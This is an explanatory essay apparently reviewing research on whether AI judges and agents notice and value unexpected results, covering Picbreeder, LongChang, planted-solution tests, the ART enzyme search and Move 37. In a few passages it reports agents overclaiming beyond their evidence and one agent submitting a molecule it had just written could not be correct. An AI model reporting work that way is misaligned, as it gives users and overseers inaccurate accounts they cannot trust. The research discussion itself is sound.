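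Spencer Silver's adhesive was more like a definition than a theorem, because its value depended on what other people later did with it. If the comparison holds, both kinds of criterion are weakest for the findings people usually call serendipitous. Gangloff suggests that a search could keep a new definition provisionally, try to prove things with it, and judge it by the results. The glue laboratory could likewise hand out samples of an odd adhesive and see whether anyone finds a use for it. That takes more work than rating the recipe, so the laboratory would still have to choose which adhesives to hand out.

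The judge also had trouble distinguishing theorems that people had singled out from close variants. A language model wrote more general, more specific or weaker versions of 1,467 such theorems, and an automated prover confirmed that the versions were true. The judge then had to find the original in each group. With trivial variants removed, it succeeded in 45 percent of groups, compared with 26 percent for guessing.

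The features scored much higher, at 62 percent, mostly because one of them was a program's measure of how predictable each statement was from the text before it in the file. Somebody had written that text to lead up to the original. Without this measure, the features showed no general ability to recognise the original. When Gangloff tested them on types of variant they had not been fitted to, the results were close to chance on two types, and on the third the features usually picked the altered version. The same difficulty would arise in choosing which recipe to keep from a glue search that produces a hundred similar ones.

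### Picbreeder with models as users

Ranking finished theorems does not affect which theorems exist. In a search, the judge's choices also determine what the search produces next, so a small bias can grow with every generation. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, examined this by rebuilding Picbreeder, the website where people bred images, with vision-language models in place of the users. These are language models that also accept images. A session works as follows:

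1. The model receives 100 images from the archive, some popular, some recent and some random. It picks one to branch from or starts from scratch.
2. It receives 15 images and picks one or more as parents of the next 15.
3. After 20 generations, it publishes one image with a title.

Other copies of the model rate samples from the archive, and their ratings affect which images later sessions receive. Earle and colleagues ran 2,000 sessions for each setting, repeated everything six times, and compared the archives with 9,758 images from the original site. Most runs used Gemini 2.5 Pro.

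The paper describes the agents as having no explicit objective, but the prompt told the model to "evolve images that resemble familiar real-world objects". That is a loose specification, whereas the original users could breed whatever they liked.

Four measures compare the archives:

- Recall is how well the best-matching image in the archive fits each of 1,824 names of common objects, according to a model that compares pictures with words.
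- Visual coverage is how widely the images differ. A program picks 100 images that are far apart, then measures how large a circle each needs for the circles together to contain the whole archive.
- Semantic coverage is the same calculation applied to one-sentence captions that a model writes for the images.
- Tree balance is how evenly the family tree of published images branches.

| Who made the choices | Recall | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Tree balance |
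|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (all choices random) | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |
| Model, default setting | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| Model, with a quarter of its selection steps random | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 | 0.249 |
| Model with no memory | 0.082 | 0.527 | 0.632 | 0.305 |
| Model with 100 personalities | 0.089 | 0.659 | 0.710 | 0.473 |
| Model with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |
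| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |

A higher number is better for the first three measures. Tree balance is harder to interpret, since random choices score highest.

At the default setting, the model closed about three quarters of the gap in recall between random choices and people, but almost none of the gap in visual coverage. It could steer towards recognisable things, but its archive was hardly more varied than one produced by random choices.

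### Favourites and small steps

The model's main fault was that it kept returning to the same kinds of image. Without random choices, an archive was likely to contain dozens of nearly identical images, such as fox shapes or fishbones. Tree balance was low because the model kept branching from the same few images, even when random choices had made the rest of the archive more varied.

Using a newer model did not solve this problem. Gemini 3 Pro scored lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro and often kept returning to mushrooms, so being better at other tasks evidently does not make a model better at exploring.

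People also seemed to take larger steps than the model. Earle and colleagues traced the ancestry of two similar pictures of cars. The human line went from a face to an eye, a frog and then a car, so the user accepted a large change of subject at the last step. The model's line went from an abstract bird to a car seat, a dashboard, a hood ornament and a car, so most of its stepping stones were already related to cars. One pair of pictures is weak evidence, but the difference is consistent with the repeated favourites.

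### Random choices, memory and personalities

Earle and colleagues tried three remedies. In one, a program sometimes replaced the model's selection with a random choice of parent or setting. Doing this a quarter of the time made the archive more varied without making its images less recognisable. Doing it at half the steps or more made the images less clear.

Giving the model more memory did not always make the archive more varied. A model that received only the current 15 images tended to publish duplicates. Adding the previous step helped a great deal, but adding ten steps made the archive less varied again, and several runs filled up with pictures of soda cans seen from above. Variety recovered when the model had the full session, but Earle and colleagues had also added an instruction to publish something new, so the improvement may not be due to memory.

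The most effective remedy was to give the model many personalities. A language model wrote up to 1,000 short traits, such as acting like a watchmaker examining gears or preferring images that evoke campfire smoke, and the program added one at random to each session. With only ten traits, each personality tended to stay in its own part of the archive. One that favoured the colour of terracotta published a long series of plain reddish squares. With 1,000 traits, a personality rarely found an image to its taste in the sample, so it had to start from one that another personality had made.

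This resembles what happened at 3M, where someone other than Silver, with a different goal, found a use for his glue. The table suggests that exploration works better with several narrow tastes than with one broad taste, even when the same model applies them all.

With 100 personalities, the model matched people on recall, and with 1,000 it exceeded them on semantic coverage by less than the margin of error. But between 10 and 20 percent of the images in these archives were fine-grained, noisy patterns that nobody could interpret. Such patterns were almost absent at other settings. Earle and colleagues compare them to adversarial images, which make a model report something a person cannot see. A model will still caption such a pattern if asked, and different patterns get very different captions, so a set of meaningless images can appear to cover a wide range of subjects.

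The high score for semantic coverage is therefore poor evidence that the model matched human variety. Goodhart's law does not explain the score, because the agents were not rewarded for semantic coverage, but a search that did reward it could probably fill its archive with noise. Earle and colleagues propose captioning the same image several times, since captions of a real subject should agree.

They also think that the human archive is still better, and that the models' archives lack boldness and discernment. This is their impression, and they knew which archive was which. They suggest studies in which people judge the images, which would test both the impression and the measures. The models may also have had too little time, since most runs were about a fifth as long as the human archive. A run of the full length, with full memory, costs about $10,000.

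### Agreement between human and model ratings

*A Matter of Interest* directly compared how 12 language models and 63 people with some college mathematics rated competition problems for interest, on a scale from 0 to 100. Depending on the model, its average ratings accounted for 48 to 78 percent of the variation in people's averages. When the people were split randomly into two halves, one half's ratings accounted for 72 percent of the variation in the other's, so the best models were about as close to the average person as the data could show. However, the study used only 18 problems, two of which checked whether people were paying attention.

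The models were much worse at reproducing the spread of opinion. If three people rate a problem 20, 50 and 80, and a model rates it 50 three times, the averages are identical, but the model's ratings would have to move by 20 points on average to match the people's. By this measure, two halves of the human group were 9.5 points apart, and the models were 12.4 to 21.9 points from people. A combination of four models was 9.1 points from people.

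The spread in people's ratings matters for serendipity because a judge that predicts only the average can miss a finding that appeals to one person, as Silver's glue did to Fry.

Models' ratings of interest were also tied to their ratings of difficulty. On average, a person's difficulty ratings accounted for 47 percent of the variation in that person's interest ratings. For models trained to reason at length, the figure was 90 percent or more, so a search guided by such a model might select problems that are hard rather than interesting. Models agreed with people much less on problems that language models had written, where the best judge accounted for only about 11 percent of the variation in human ratings.

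Two smaller comparisons gave similar results. In *Which Mathematical Context Supports Target-Aligned Conjecture Generation?* (2026), a mathematician and a model judge rated the quality of 15 conjectures written by a language model. Their ratings correlated at 0.60, but with so few conjectures the true figure could be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.85. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) compares models' and people's ratings of how much fun 121 games would be. More advanced models' ratings were not consistently closer to people's, and people often disagreed with each other.

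Agreement is lower still for research ideas. Gu and Krenn (2024), in *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs*, had 110 research group leaders rate 4,451 project ideas that a language model had written for them. About a quarter received one of the top two ratings out of five. GPT-4o, which had not seen any of the ratings, ranked a highly rated idea above a lower-rated one 67 percent of the time. A small neural network trained on some of the ratings did so 63 percent of the time, using only measurements of how each idea's concepts were connected in the scientific literature.

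The network did slightly better in the top five choices, where 49 percent of its picks were highly rated, against 46 percent of GPT-4o's. Gu and Krenn also found that the group leaders rated ideas built on concepts with high predicted citations as slightly less interesting than ideas built on random concepts. That difference could be due to chance, but the result does not support using predicted citations as a proxy for interest.

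### Choosing and combining criteria

Hand-written features work best when a program can measure the structure of a candidate and there are many past choices to learn from. Mathlib meets both conditions. On ordinary mathematics papers, which do not state every step of a proof, Gangloff's statement features scored 0.529 and the proof features 0.626, while the judge scored 0.669. A program that can simulate the candidate may also do better than a judge that only reads about it. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025), features computed from simulated play were better than most language models at predicting how much fun people expected a game to be. Another advantage of features is that a person can read their weights and object to them.

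A model judge is the better choice when the candidates are informal or there are no past ratings to learn from. A model's answers can also be used as inputs to a formula. AutoDiscovery's measure of surprise, for example, matched people's judgements far better when it was calculated from changes in a model's answers than when the model rated surprise directly.

Combining the features with the judge helps because they make different mistakes. Suppose a valuable theorem gets 0.9 from the features and 0.4 from the judge, while a dull one gets 0.5 from each. The judge alone would rank the dull theorem higher, but adding the scores puts the valuable one ahead, 1.3 to 1.0. On Mathlib, adding the features raised the score of the judge that saw the proofs by 0.014 to 0.041. A second language model would probably add less, because the two judges Gangloff tried ranked theorems very similarly.

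Combining criteria cannot save a candidate that all of them reject. If the features and the judge both undervalue weak glue, adding their scores will only make the rejection look better supported. A search can guard against this by keeping some candidates at random. The Picbreeder runs suggest that this can do little harm, since a quarter of the selection steps could be random without making the images any less recognisable.

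## Whether AI agents follow up results they did not expect

A model judge rates the candidates that a program gives it. An AI agent, meaning a language model that takes actions and receives their results, can also choose the next experiment, so it can interrupt its plan to look into something odd. Doing this well takes three abilities:

- **Noticing:** the agent registers that a result conflicts with what it expected.
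- **Taking the detour:** it judges that the conflict deserves time and changes its plan.
- **Establishing:** it runs experiments that show what the result means and rule out other explanations.

People can notice an unexpected result without investigating it, or investigate it without explaining it correctly. Fleming's colleagues, for example, saw his plate and forgot it. An agent looking for a strong glue could likewise record that a joint peeled apart cleanly and carry on, or it could investigate for a day and wrongly conclude that the metal was greasy. The final score would be the same in both cases, so a test has to examine the steps the agent took to tell them apart.

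### A room with one altered law

The most direct test is LongChang, a set of 15 simulated worlds that Yang, Wang and colleagues describe in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026). The agent controls a glass room containing balls and boxes, which it can push, throw, hold and release. It can also wait, or build apparatus from parts such as rods, hinges and springs. One world follows ordinary physics, and each of the other 14 changes a single law. In one, heavier objects fall more slowly. In another, whenever the red ball is launched, a green ball copies its launch velocity 12 seconds later.

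The agent gets no research task and no hint that anything is unusual. Its prompt begins "Explore freely and report what you learn." At each turn it writes a note and takes an action, and it may stop at any time within a 100-turn limit. Its final report may contain only interpretations it wrote down while exploring, so it can't work out the law afterwards and claim to have been testing it.

Another language model, GPT-6.1-Sol, grades the report using the true law and the full record of the run. A report counts as a discovery only if it is both correct and supported. It is correct if it identifies the altered law, including which objects the law affects and what triggers it. It is supported if the recorded experiments justify every claim in it, at the level of certainty stated.

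Yang and colleagues tested 12 models. Judging by their percentages, they ran each model three times per scene, giving 42 runs in altered worlds and 3 in the ordinary world, which served as the control.

| Model | Correct law | Supported report | Discovery | Average turns | Control reports rejected, of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 19.0% | 97.6% | 16.7% | 39 | 0 |
| Claude-Opus-5 | 16.7% | 0% | 0% | 86 | 0 |
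| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 7.1% | 0% | 0% | 42 | 2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 4.8% | 0% | 0% | 92 | 3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 4.8% | 0% | 0% | 88 | 1 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 4.8% | 0% | 0% | 36 | 1 |
| Kimi-K3 | 2.4% | 0% | 0% | 84 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 0% | 38.1% | 0% | 37 | 0 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 0% | 19.0% | 0% | 11 | 0 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0% | 9.5% | 0% | 27 | 0 |
| Grok-4.7 | 0% | 2.4% | 0% | 85 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 46 | 2 |

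GPT-6-Astra made seven discoveries and the other 11 models made none. Claude-Opus-5 identified the law in seven runs, one fewer than GPT-6-Astra, but scored zero because none of its reports passed the check on evidence. One overconfident sentence is enough to fail that check, even if the rest of the report is right.

GPT-6-Astra had the opposite problem. The evidence nearly always supported its reports, but they usually stated less than the whole law. In one scene it showed that the red balls it had tested attract each other, but not how the pull changes with distance or whether it applies to other red balls. The grader marked this as a failure to identify the law, though anyone who saw two balls attract each other in a real laboratory would think it important. The discovery rate counts only complete discoveries, so agents must notice unexpected effects more often than that rate suggests.

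The grading is open to question. GPT-6.1-Sol comes from the same company as the only successful model, and GPT-6-Astra reviewed every agent's apparatus designs. Models may favour reports written in a style like their own. Yang and colleagues used no human annotation, so no person checked the grades.

### The ball that started again

In one scene, a hidden force drives the red ball north, and pushing or throwing any object switches that force off for ten seconds. At first, GPT-6-Astra took the ball's stopping as evidence that no lasting force existed. Later, while GPT-6-Astra was holding the blue ball, the red ball began to move on its own. GPT-6-Astra postponed its planned collision test, measured how long the red ball took to restart, and checked whether pushing the blue ball also reset the delay. It then worked out the law.

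Gemini-3.7-Flash began with the same scene and the same prompt. It observed a similar restart and carried on with its planned tests.

One agent clearly took a detour here and the other did not, but Yang and colleagues chose the pair as an illustration. GPT-6-Astra discovered the law in only a third of its runs in this scene, so even the successful model either does not reliably follow up the restart or does not always manage to explain it.

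In a different scene, a red ball and a blue ball touched and both changed colour, then touched again and changed back. Either the balls were swapping colours, or each contact was flipping red to blue and blue to red. Both explanations fit everything GPT-6-Astra had seen. But two red balls would stay red if balls swap colours, and turn blue if contact flips them. To establish which explanation was right, GPT-6-Astra made two red balls collide, and both stayed red.

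### Finding laws that are not there

The ordinary room, which has no altered law, is a check on false alarms, because an agent that treated everything as strange would never miss an anomaly. The grader rejected 13 of the 36 reports from this room (36.1 percent) because they claimed an altered law that did not exist or gave an unsupported explanation of ordinary physics. For example, DeepSeek-Flash saw a ball travel further on a grey tile after an equal push and concluded that the tile had low friction. The tile was only decoration, and the ball was already moving before each push, so its starting speed could explain the difference.

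Such errors do more harm when a search tests thousands of candidates. They come more from poor experimental skill than from inattention, since DeepSeek-Flash noticed a difference and pursued it but did not start the ball from rest, as it needed to.

An anomaly should be easier to spot in the simulated room than in a real laboratory, where gauges come loose and samples get dirty. But an agent that knows it is in a simulation could reasonably dismiss odd motion as a bug. LongChang also leaves out the question of value, since any law the designers altered counts as worth finding.

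### Solutions left in plain sight

A simpler experiment tested whether agents use a solution they have seen. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) took three sets of computer tasks and gave the agent access to the complete solution to each task. The solution was available either as a file in the agent's working folder or through a command that the help page said would return the complete solution. They counted how often the file or command appeared in the text the agent received, and how often the agent opened or ran it. The ranges below cover three models.

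| Tasks | Solution appeared | Agent used it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (general command-line work) | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench (fixing software faults) | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld (everyday tasks such as email) | 91–100% | 0.3–6% |

An agent might avoid a file containing the solution because it suspects a trap or regards copying as cheating. Engländer and colleagues had a language model read what two of the agents wrote after the solution appeared. The model found no case in which an agent expressed suspicion, and in at most 5 percent of cases the agent said it preferred its own approach. An agent's written reasoning can leave out what influenced it, so this result does not completely rule out a trained reluctance to cheat.

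Two other results make deliberate avoidance less likely. On Terminal-Bench, asking the agent when the file first appeared to reflect on whether anything it had observed could be relevant raised use of the file from 37 to 53 percent. Giving the same model, gpt-oss-120b, more room to reason raised use from 11 to 37 percent. Renaming the file made little difference, even when the new name was an instruction to read it first.

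Some agents did not notice the solution and others noticed it but did not look into it, in proportions that varied by task. Of the Terminal-Bench runs in which gpt-oss-120b ignored the solution, half never mentioned it and another 45 percent mentioned it without any plan to look at it. On SWE-Bench, 97 percent never mentioned it.

Agents seem to fail to follow up unexpected results partly because they rely on practised routines. Adding an editing tool on SWE-Bench raised gpt-oss-120b's success rate from 47 to 51 percent but cut its use of the solution available in its environment from 17 to 11 percent. Engländer and colleagues suggest that an agent with a familiar tool uses it straight away instead of examining its surroundings. They also tried three ways of training agents to use what they came across, and none worked.

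The planted solutions were unexpected but helped with the task the agent already had, so Royston Roberts would have called finding one pseudoserendipity. An agent that passes over a solution to its own task seems unlikely to follow up a result that is useful only for another task.

### Planted false results

*InquiTree* (Cui, 2026) reversed the experiment by planting false results. It turned 30 neuroscience papers into interactive investigations. The agent proposes a topic and then a study, and the program returns the paper's result or, some of the time, a plausible false one. The agent then chooses whether to repeat the study, explore another topic or draw a conclusion. The prompt recommends repeating a study if its outcome looks unreliable. Cui counted a false result as spotted if the agent immediately repeated the study.

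The models included o3, GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. When Cui showed them the false results in isolation and asked whether each was scientifically valid, many were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Inside a long investigation, they could spot fewer than half. Cui attributes this to agents becoming less critical of what they have just been told while they plan their next step and keep their account coherent.

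That explanation is plausible, but the two figures measure different things. Guessing gets about 50 percent of yes-or-no questions right, whereas an agent that never repeats a study spots no false results, however good its judgement. Suppose an agent repeats 30 of 100 false results and 2 of 100 true ones. It has spotted only 30 percent of the false results, but it can clearly tell the two kinds apart. Cui reports a similar pattern, in which agents repeated true results far less often than false ones. The agents seem to have had some sense of which results were doubtful and to have failed mainly by acting on it too rarely.

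### Evidence gathered and then ignored

An agent can also run the right experiment and fail to use the result. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, studied this in more than 25,000 runs by three models. The tasks covered eight scientific domains and ranged from routine molecular simulations to identifying unknown ions in a solution.

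For 626 of the runs, a language model labelled each step as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence and so on, and drew links between the steps. Evidence counted as ignored if it had no link to a later step. On this measure, agents ignored evidence in 68 percent of the runs. They revised a belief because evidence refuted it in only 26 percent. The results differed a great deal among the three models.

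| Share of runs in which | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| some evidence went unused | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| evidence led to a revised belief | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| no hypothesis was ever revised | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| a contradiction stayed unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |

The 68 percent is the share of runs with at least one unused result, not the share of evidence that agents ignored. An agent that gathers more evidence therefore has more chances to be counted. That may be why Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to make the most tool calls, has the worst figure in the first row and the best in the second. The rate was highest, at 82 percent, in routine workflows, where much of the output needs no response, and was 60 percent in tasks that required testing hypotheses. The 26 percent is also easy to misread, because an agent whose first hypothesis was right had nothing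 to revise.

In two cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to act on evidence it already had when asked to identify a molecule from its spectra. In one, it obtained a list of 20 candidates that included the right one, then guessed at structures without consulting the list. In the other, it simulated the spectrum of its proposed molecule and found that one signal should come from six hydrogen atoms, while the measured signal came from three. It correctly wrote that the molecule could not be the one it had proposed, but then attributed the mismatch to errors in the simulation and submitted that molecule anyway.

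Claude Sonnet 4.5 also labelled the runs. Human experts agreed with 95.7 percent of its labels on a sample of 25 runs, but they seem mainly to have judged whether the links it drew were right. That is a weaker check on links it missed, and evidence counts as ignored when a link is missing.

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that better software around the model will not fix these habits. In their analysis, the model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4 percent of the explained variation in success, and the choice between two ways of connecting it to its tools accounted for 1.5 percent. The two ways differed mainly in how the model expressed its actions, so the comparison doesn't rule out a benefit from the kind of reminder Engländer and colleagues tried. The conclusion is better supported by a second experiment, which started agents partway through previously successful runs. In routine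 work, one or two steps from the earlier run were enough to help, but in the harder domains the head start helped only when the run was nearly finished.

### Surprising uses for known drugs

Choosing a promising lead is difficult even without an experiment to run. SerenQA, the benchmark in *Assessing LLMs for Serendipity Discovery in Knowledge Graphs*, has 1,529 questions based on a database of links between drugs, genes and diseases. For each question, its designers selected roughly the most surprising fifth of the known answers and removed the links leading to them. The model starts from the remaining answers and follows other links for up to three steps, keeping the 30 most promising at each step.

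In one version, six people, including three physicians, refined the ranking of which answers were surprising. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, had a match rate of 9.5 percent with their choices, compared with 13.4 percent when the choices came from a formula for relevance, novelty and surprise. Giving the model a written summary of the known links lowered its match rate with the experts to 6.1 percent, possibly because the summaries contained mistakes.

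These rates are low, but the scoring is strict. A model gets no credit for finding a promising drug outside the chosen set, which is a weakness in a test of surprising answers. The experts also started from rankings produced by language models, so their choices were not fully independent. The models tested are now old, and stronger ones may do better. Even a perfect score would show only that a model can recover links that someone had already recorded.

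### Recognition, persistence or experimental skill

Yang and colleagues changed GPT-6-Astra's conditions in three ways, which gives some idea of what was holding it back.

| Condition | Discovery rate | Discoveries, of 42 | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free exploration | 16.7% | 7 | 39 |
| Task and hint | 28.6% | 12 | 31 |
| No tool building | 4.8% | 2 | 39 |
| Limit of 500 turns | 14.3% | 6 | 41 |

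With the hint, the agent knew that the laws might be altered and had a clue about the scene. If noticing the alteration had been the main obstacle, the clue should have mostly removed it. Discoveries rose from 7 to 12, but 30 runs still failed, nearly all because the agent did not identify the full law in its report. This evidence is weaker if the clues were vague, and with 42 runs per condition, chance could explain a difference of five discoveries. Chance could also explain the fall from 7 to 2 without tools, though a pendulum or a set of scales would help in measuring a hidden force.

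GPT-6-Astra stopped after about 40 turns under either limit, sometimes with questions still open, so the larger limit did not test whether more experiments would help. *LLM Agents for Knowledge Discovery in Atomic Layer Processing* (Werbrouck, Lindsay and colleagues, 2025) is more informative because it also tested agents that were required to continue. The agents had to work out the rules of an imaginary market where aliens refuse to sell anything with a *p* or an *m* in its name. Most models tried a few words and stopped. Many started with "apple", and some then concluded that the aliens reject words with a double *p*. Results improved markedly when the prompt required a set number of experiments.

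An agent needs more persistence to find a rarer anomaly. The market's rule rejects about 32 percent of common English words, so an agent choosing words at random would get its first rejection after about three tries. A ban on the letter *z* would reject only 1.3 percent, and the first rejection would take about 78 tries on average.

Persistence was not enough in a second test, which used a simulated reactor that deposits thin films from two invented chemicals. To get proper growth, the agent had to heat one chemical from 300 to 550 kelvin and release it in pulses of at least 40 seconds. Given an hour of simulated time, the agent settled for describing a very slow growth process in every run. Doubling the time made no difference. Werbrouck and colleagues then told the agent roughly how much a single layer of material should weigh. In one of three runs, it found the full process. In another,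 it found a different kind of growth and mislabelled it, and in the third it still described only the slow process.

Three runs are weak evidence, but the result fits Simon's point that surprise depends on expectations. With more time, the agent took more measurements, but it still had no expected weight to compare them with.

Amayuelas and colleagues treat following up unexpected results as a condition of real curiosity. They argue that an agent should keep a model of how its surroundings respond, choose experiments by how much they are likely to improve that model, and use the improved model in later experiments. By this standard, an agent that generates varied hypotheses and tests them in any order is only sampling. A laboratory could easily apply part of this idea by requiring the agent to write down the result it expects before each experiment and to explain any large mismatch. This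 would help the agent notice unexpected results and might lead it to investigate more of them, but it would not improve its explanations.

The obstacle to following up unexpected results probably differs from model to model. The agents that passed over planted solutions often failed to notice them. Claude-Opus-5 found altered laws about as often as GPT-6-Astra but claimed more than it had shown. GPT-6-Astra, the most successful explorer in LongChang, failed mostly at establishing the whole law, and it stopped with more than half its turns unused. Most of the evidence that agents overlook anomalies comes from models released in 2024 and 2025, so it is a poor guide to how often the newest agents do.

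None of these tests required an agent to work out what an unexpected result might be good for. In the glue laboratory, a careful agent might establish why Silver's recipe peels off cleanly, report the finding with full evidence, and still recommend throwing the recipe away.

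## Who recognised the value in reported machine discoveries

Reported discoveries can show who recognised a finding's value, because people have since used them or argued about them. Three cases are documented well enough to distinguish what someone specified, what was found and who valued it: a move in the game of Go, a computer-designed quantum experiment, and an enzyme system that the AI company Anthropic announced in September 2026.

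### Move 37

In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a match of the board game Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. On move 37 of the second game, which AlphaGo won, it played a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing one, on the fifth line from the edge of the board. Players learn from a young age to use this move only on the third or fourth line. David Silver, who was in Seoul with the DeepMind team, recalls in *AI Finds A Way* that some players thought AlphaGo's operator had made a mistake.

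The designers had specified the goal completely, since a program can determine who has won a game of Go by counting the score. They had not told AlphaGo to seek or avoid strange shoulder hits. The move is therefore a new instance, which is the first grade of recognition.

Like most chess programs, AlphaGo chose its moves by estimating its chances of winning. It learned to make this estimate from a huge number of games, without anyone writing down what makes a position promising. Training did use a written standard, however, because it corrected the estimate against the results of finished games, which were decided by the rules of Go.

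AlphaGo played move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol because it estimated that the move gave it a high chance of winning. DeepMind reported that the program's model of human play put the chance of a person choosing that move at about one in ten thousand. Surprise played no part in the choice, and AlphaGo would have played an unsurprising move if its estimate for that move had been higher.

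Marc Lanctot, who helped build AlphaGo, was watching with colleagues in DeepMind's London office when the program made its surprising move. They knew at once that the move was interesting but could not say whether it was good. Their commentator paused, then tried to work out what the move was for, and the room spent the next hour or two unsure how the game would go.

The move gained wider value because players treated it as an idea about Go and not just as a way to win one game. Silver says players now consider such moves reasonable. Top players also study corner openings from AlphaGo Zero, a later version that rediscovered the traditional human openings during training and then dropped some of them for its own. Lanctot credits the creative moves of such programs for an improvement in human play reported in a 2023 paper. But players have also had very strong programs to practise with since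 that game, so one move can't explain much of the improvement.

The players gave up a rule of thumb about shoulder hits on the fifth line, but they didn't change their standard for a good game. The rule had only ever been a means of winning, and a teacher from 2015 who saw enough games won with such moves would presumably have given it up too.

The poker program Libratus, which beat leading professionals in 2017, sometimes bet many times the size of the pot. Noam Brown, who led its development, says that top players had ignored such large bets because they associated them with bad players, but began using them more after the match. A model judge trained on expert writing about poker or Go would probably have marked down both these bets and move 37. Each program had a written goal that took no account of how experts usually played, which is an advantage of a fixed specification when one is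 available.

Even a complete specification may leave out something people care about. Diplodocus, a program for a version of the board game Diplomacy in which players cannot talk, tended to open with a large navy when it played Germany. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player, thinks copying this opening would raise his average result, but he still won't play it in full because he hates the thought of throwing away a game he would otherwise have done well in.

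### An experiment that should not have worked

In 2014 Mario Krenn, a physicist then in Vienna, and his colleagues began to automate the design of experiments with entangled photons. Entangled photons are particles of light whose measurements match in ways that no separate description of each particle can explain. Physicists had been designing such experiments by intuition, which limited how complicated the experiments could get. Krenn's program, Melvin, combined crystals, mirrors and other standard parts in simulation and calculated the quantum state each arrangement would produce. It kept the arrangements whose states had the properties the physicists wanted.

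Krenn at first suspected that one of these came from a bug, because the arrangement did not seem to contain what it needed to entangle the photons in that way. It turned out to be correct, and he and his colleagues worked out why.

The principle is easiest to see with two photons. A laser shines through two crystals in a row, and each crystal occasionally turns some of the light into a pair of photons. Suppose that pairs from the first crystal are both horizontally polarised (HH) and pairs from the second are both vertically polarised (VV). Neither kind of pair is entangled. The physicists then align the crystals so that photons from the first leave along exactly the same paths as photons from the second. If nothing anywhere records which crystal produced a pair, quantum mechanics describes the pair as a combination of the two possibilities:

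state = (HH + VV) ÷ √2

This state is entangled. Each photon is equally likely to be horizontal or vertical, but their polarisations always match. Krenn and colleagues published the general method in 2017 as "entanglement by path identity" and extended it to more photons and to properties with more than two values. Physicists had overlapped photon paths in simpler experiments in the early 1990s, so Melvin had partly rediscovered an old arrangement and put it to a new use.

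The physicists recognised that Melvin's design used a technique that would work in many other experiments. Melvin had no measure of how widely a technique applied, and could identify the design only as a new solution. Krenn seems to have examined it because he did not believe the result. A laboratory that sent every successful design straight to a robot would have produced the entangled photons but missed the technique.

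FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes programs and an automatic evaluator scores them, is a better documented example of the same division of labour. One of its problems was to find the largest set of points in a many-dimensional grid with no three in a line. The evaluator gave a high score to a program for a variant of this problem, but the researchers had to read the code to find an idea they could reuse. They noticed that the program used only each position's remainder after division by four, guessed that larger sets with the matching symmetry existed, and restricted the search to those. This led to the largest improvement in 20 years in the known lower bound on the maximum size of such sets.

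### The enzyme with repeats beside it

Anthropic's search is the more interesting case for this question because, unlike those two, it had no exact test. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), its language model Claude found the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues searched for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They explain that biologists usually survey these enzymes with software that collects relatives of a known system and sorts them by features chosen beforehand. Anything unusual outside those features goes undetected unless an expert happens to look. They wanted to know whether language models could do some of that looking.

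The instruction was loose but gave the agents some direction. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, which carries CNN's report, says the biologists asked for "interesting new examples" of the enzyme. SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco* adds that the prompt directed the agents towards undescribed partner genes next to the enzyme's own gene and did not mention repeats.

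About 950 Claude agents worked for 21 hours. *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) describes the final shortlist as the candidates the AI considered particularly promising, so the ranking relied on the agents' judgement.

| Stage of the search | Number |
|---|---|
| Groups of similar proteins in the database | 1.9 billion |
| Reverse transcriptases examined | more than 200,000 |
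| Candidate systems | about 3,500 |
| Candidates given a detailed report | 20 |

The find came when a supervising agent sent another to check the DNA just before the genes of an unusual group of these enzymes. The second agent loaded the DNA as plain text, in the letters A, C, G and T. It called the stretch "spectacular" because the same short sequence repeated at regular intervals, perhaps as in CRISPR. It then counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them, compared the pattern with known systems and the literature, and filed a report for people to review.

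CRISPR is a bacterial defence against viruses that biologists first noticed as an odd run of repeats in bacterial DNA. It was later adapted for gene editing. Training on modern biology therefore gives a model good grounds for flagging repeats beside an unfamiliar enzyme as interesting. Training only on text from before 1987, when researchers first reported the repeats, would give it much weaker grounds.

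Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It consists of the enzyme, a partner gene and an array of 3 to 21 repeats. The gaps between repeats are 120 to 220 letters long, compared with about 30 in CRISPR, and the system lacks the genes for CRISPR's cutting proteins. Laboratory work showed that the array produces short RNAs. In earlier measurements from one virus that infects staphylococci, these RNAs made up as much as 8 percent of the virus's RNA fifteen minutes after infection.

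### One success and ten misses

Yoon and colleagues reran the whole search ten times, according to SMARTmania. The agents nearly always reached the same group of enzymes, but they never loaded the DNA in front of the genes, so they missed the array of repeats every time. When the team gave that sequence directly to the most capable models, the models spotted the repeats in at least 90 percent of attempts.

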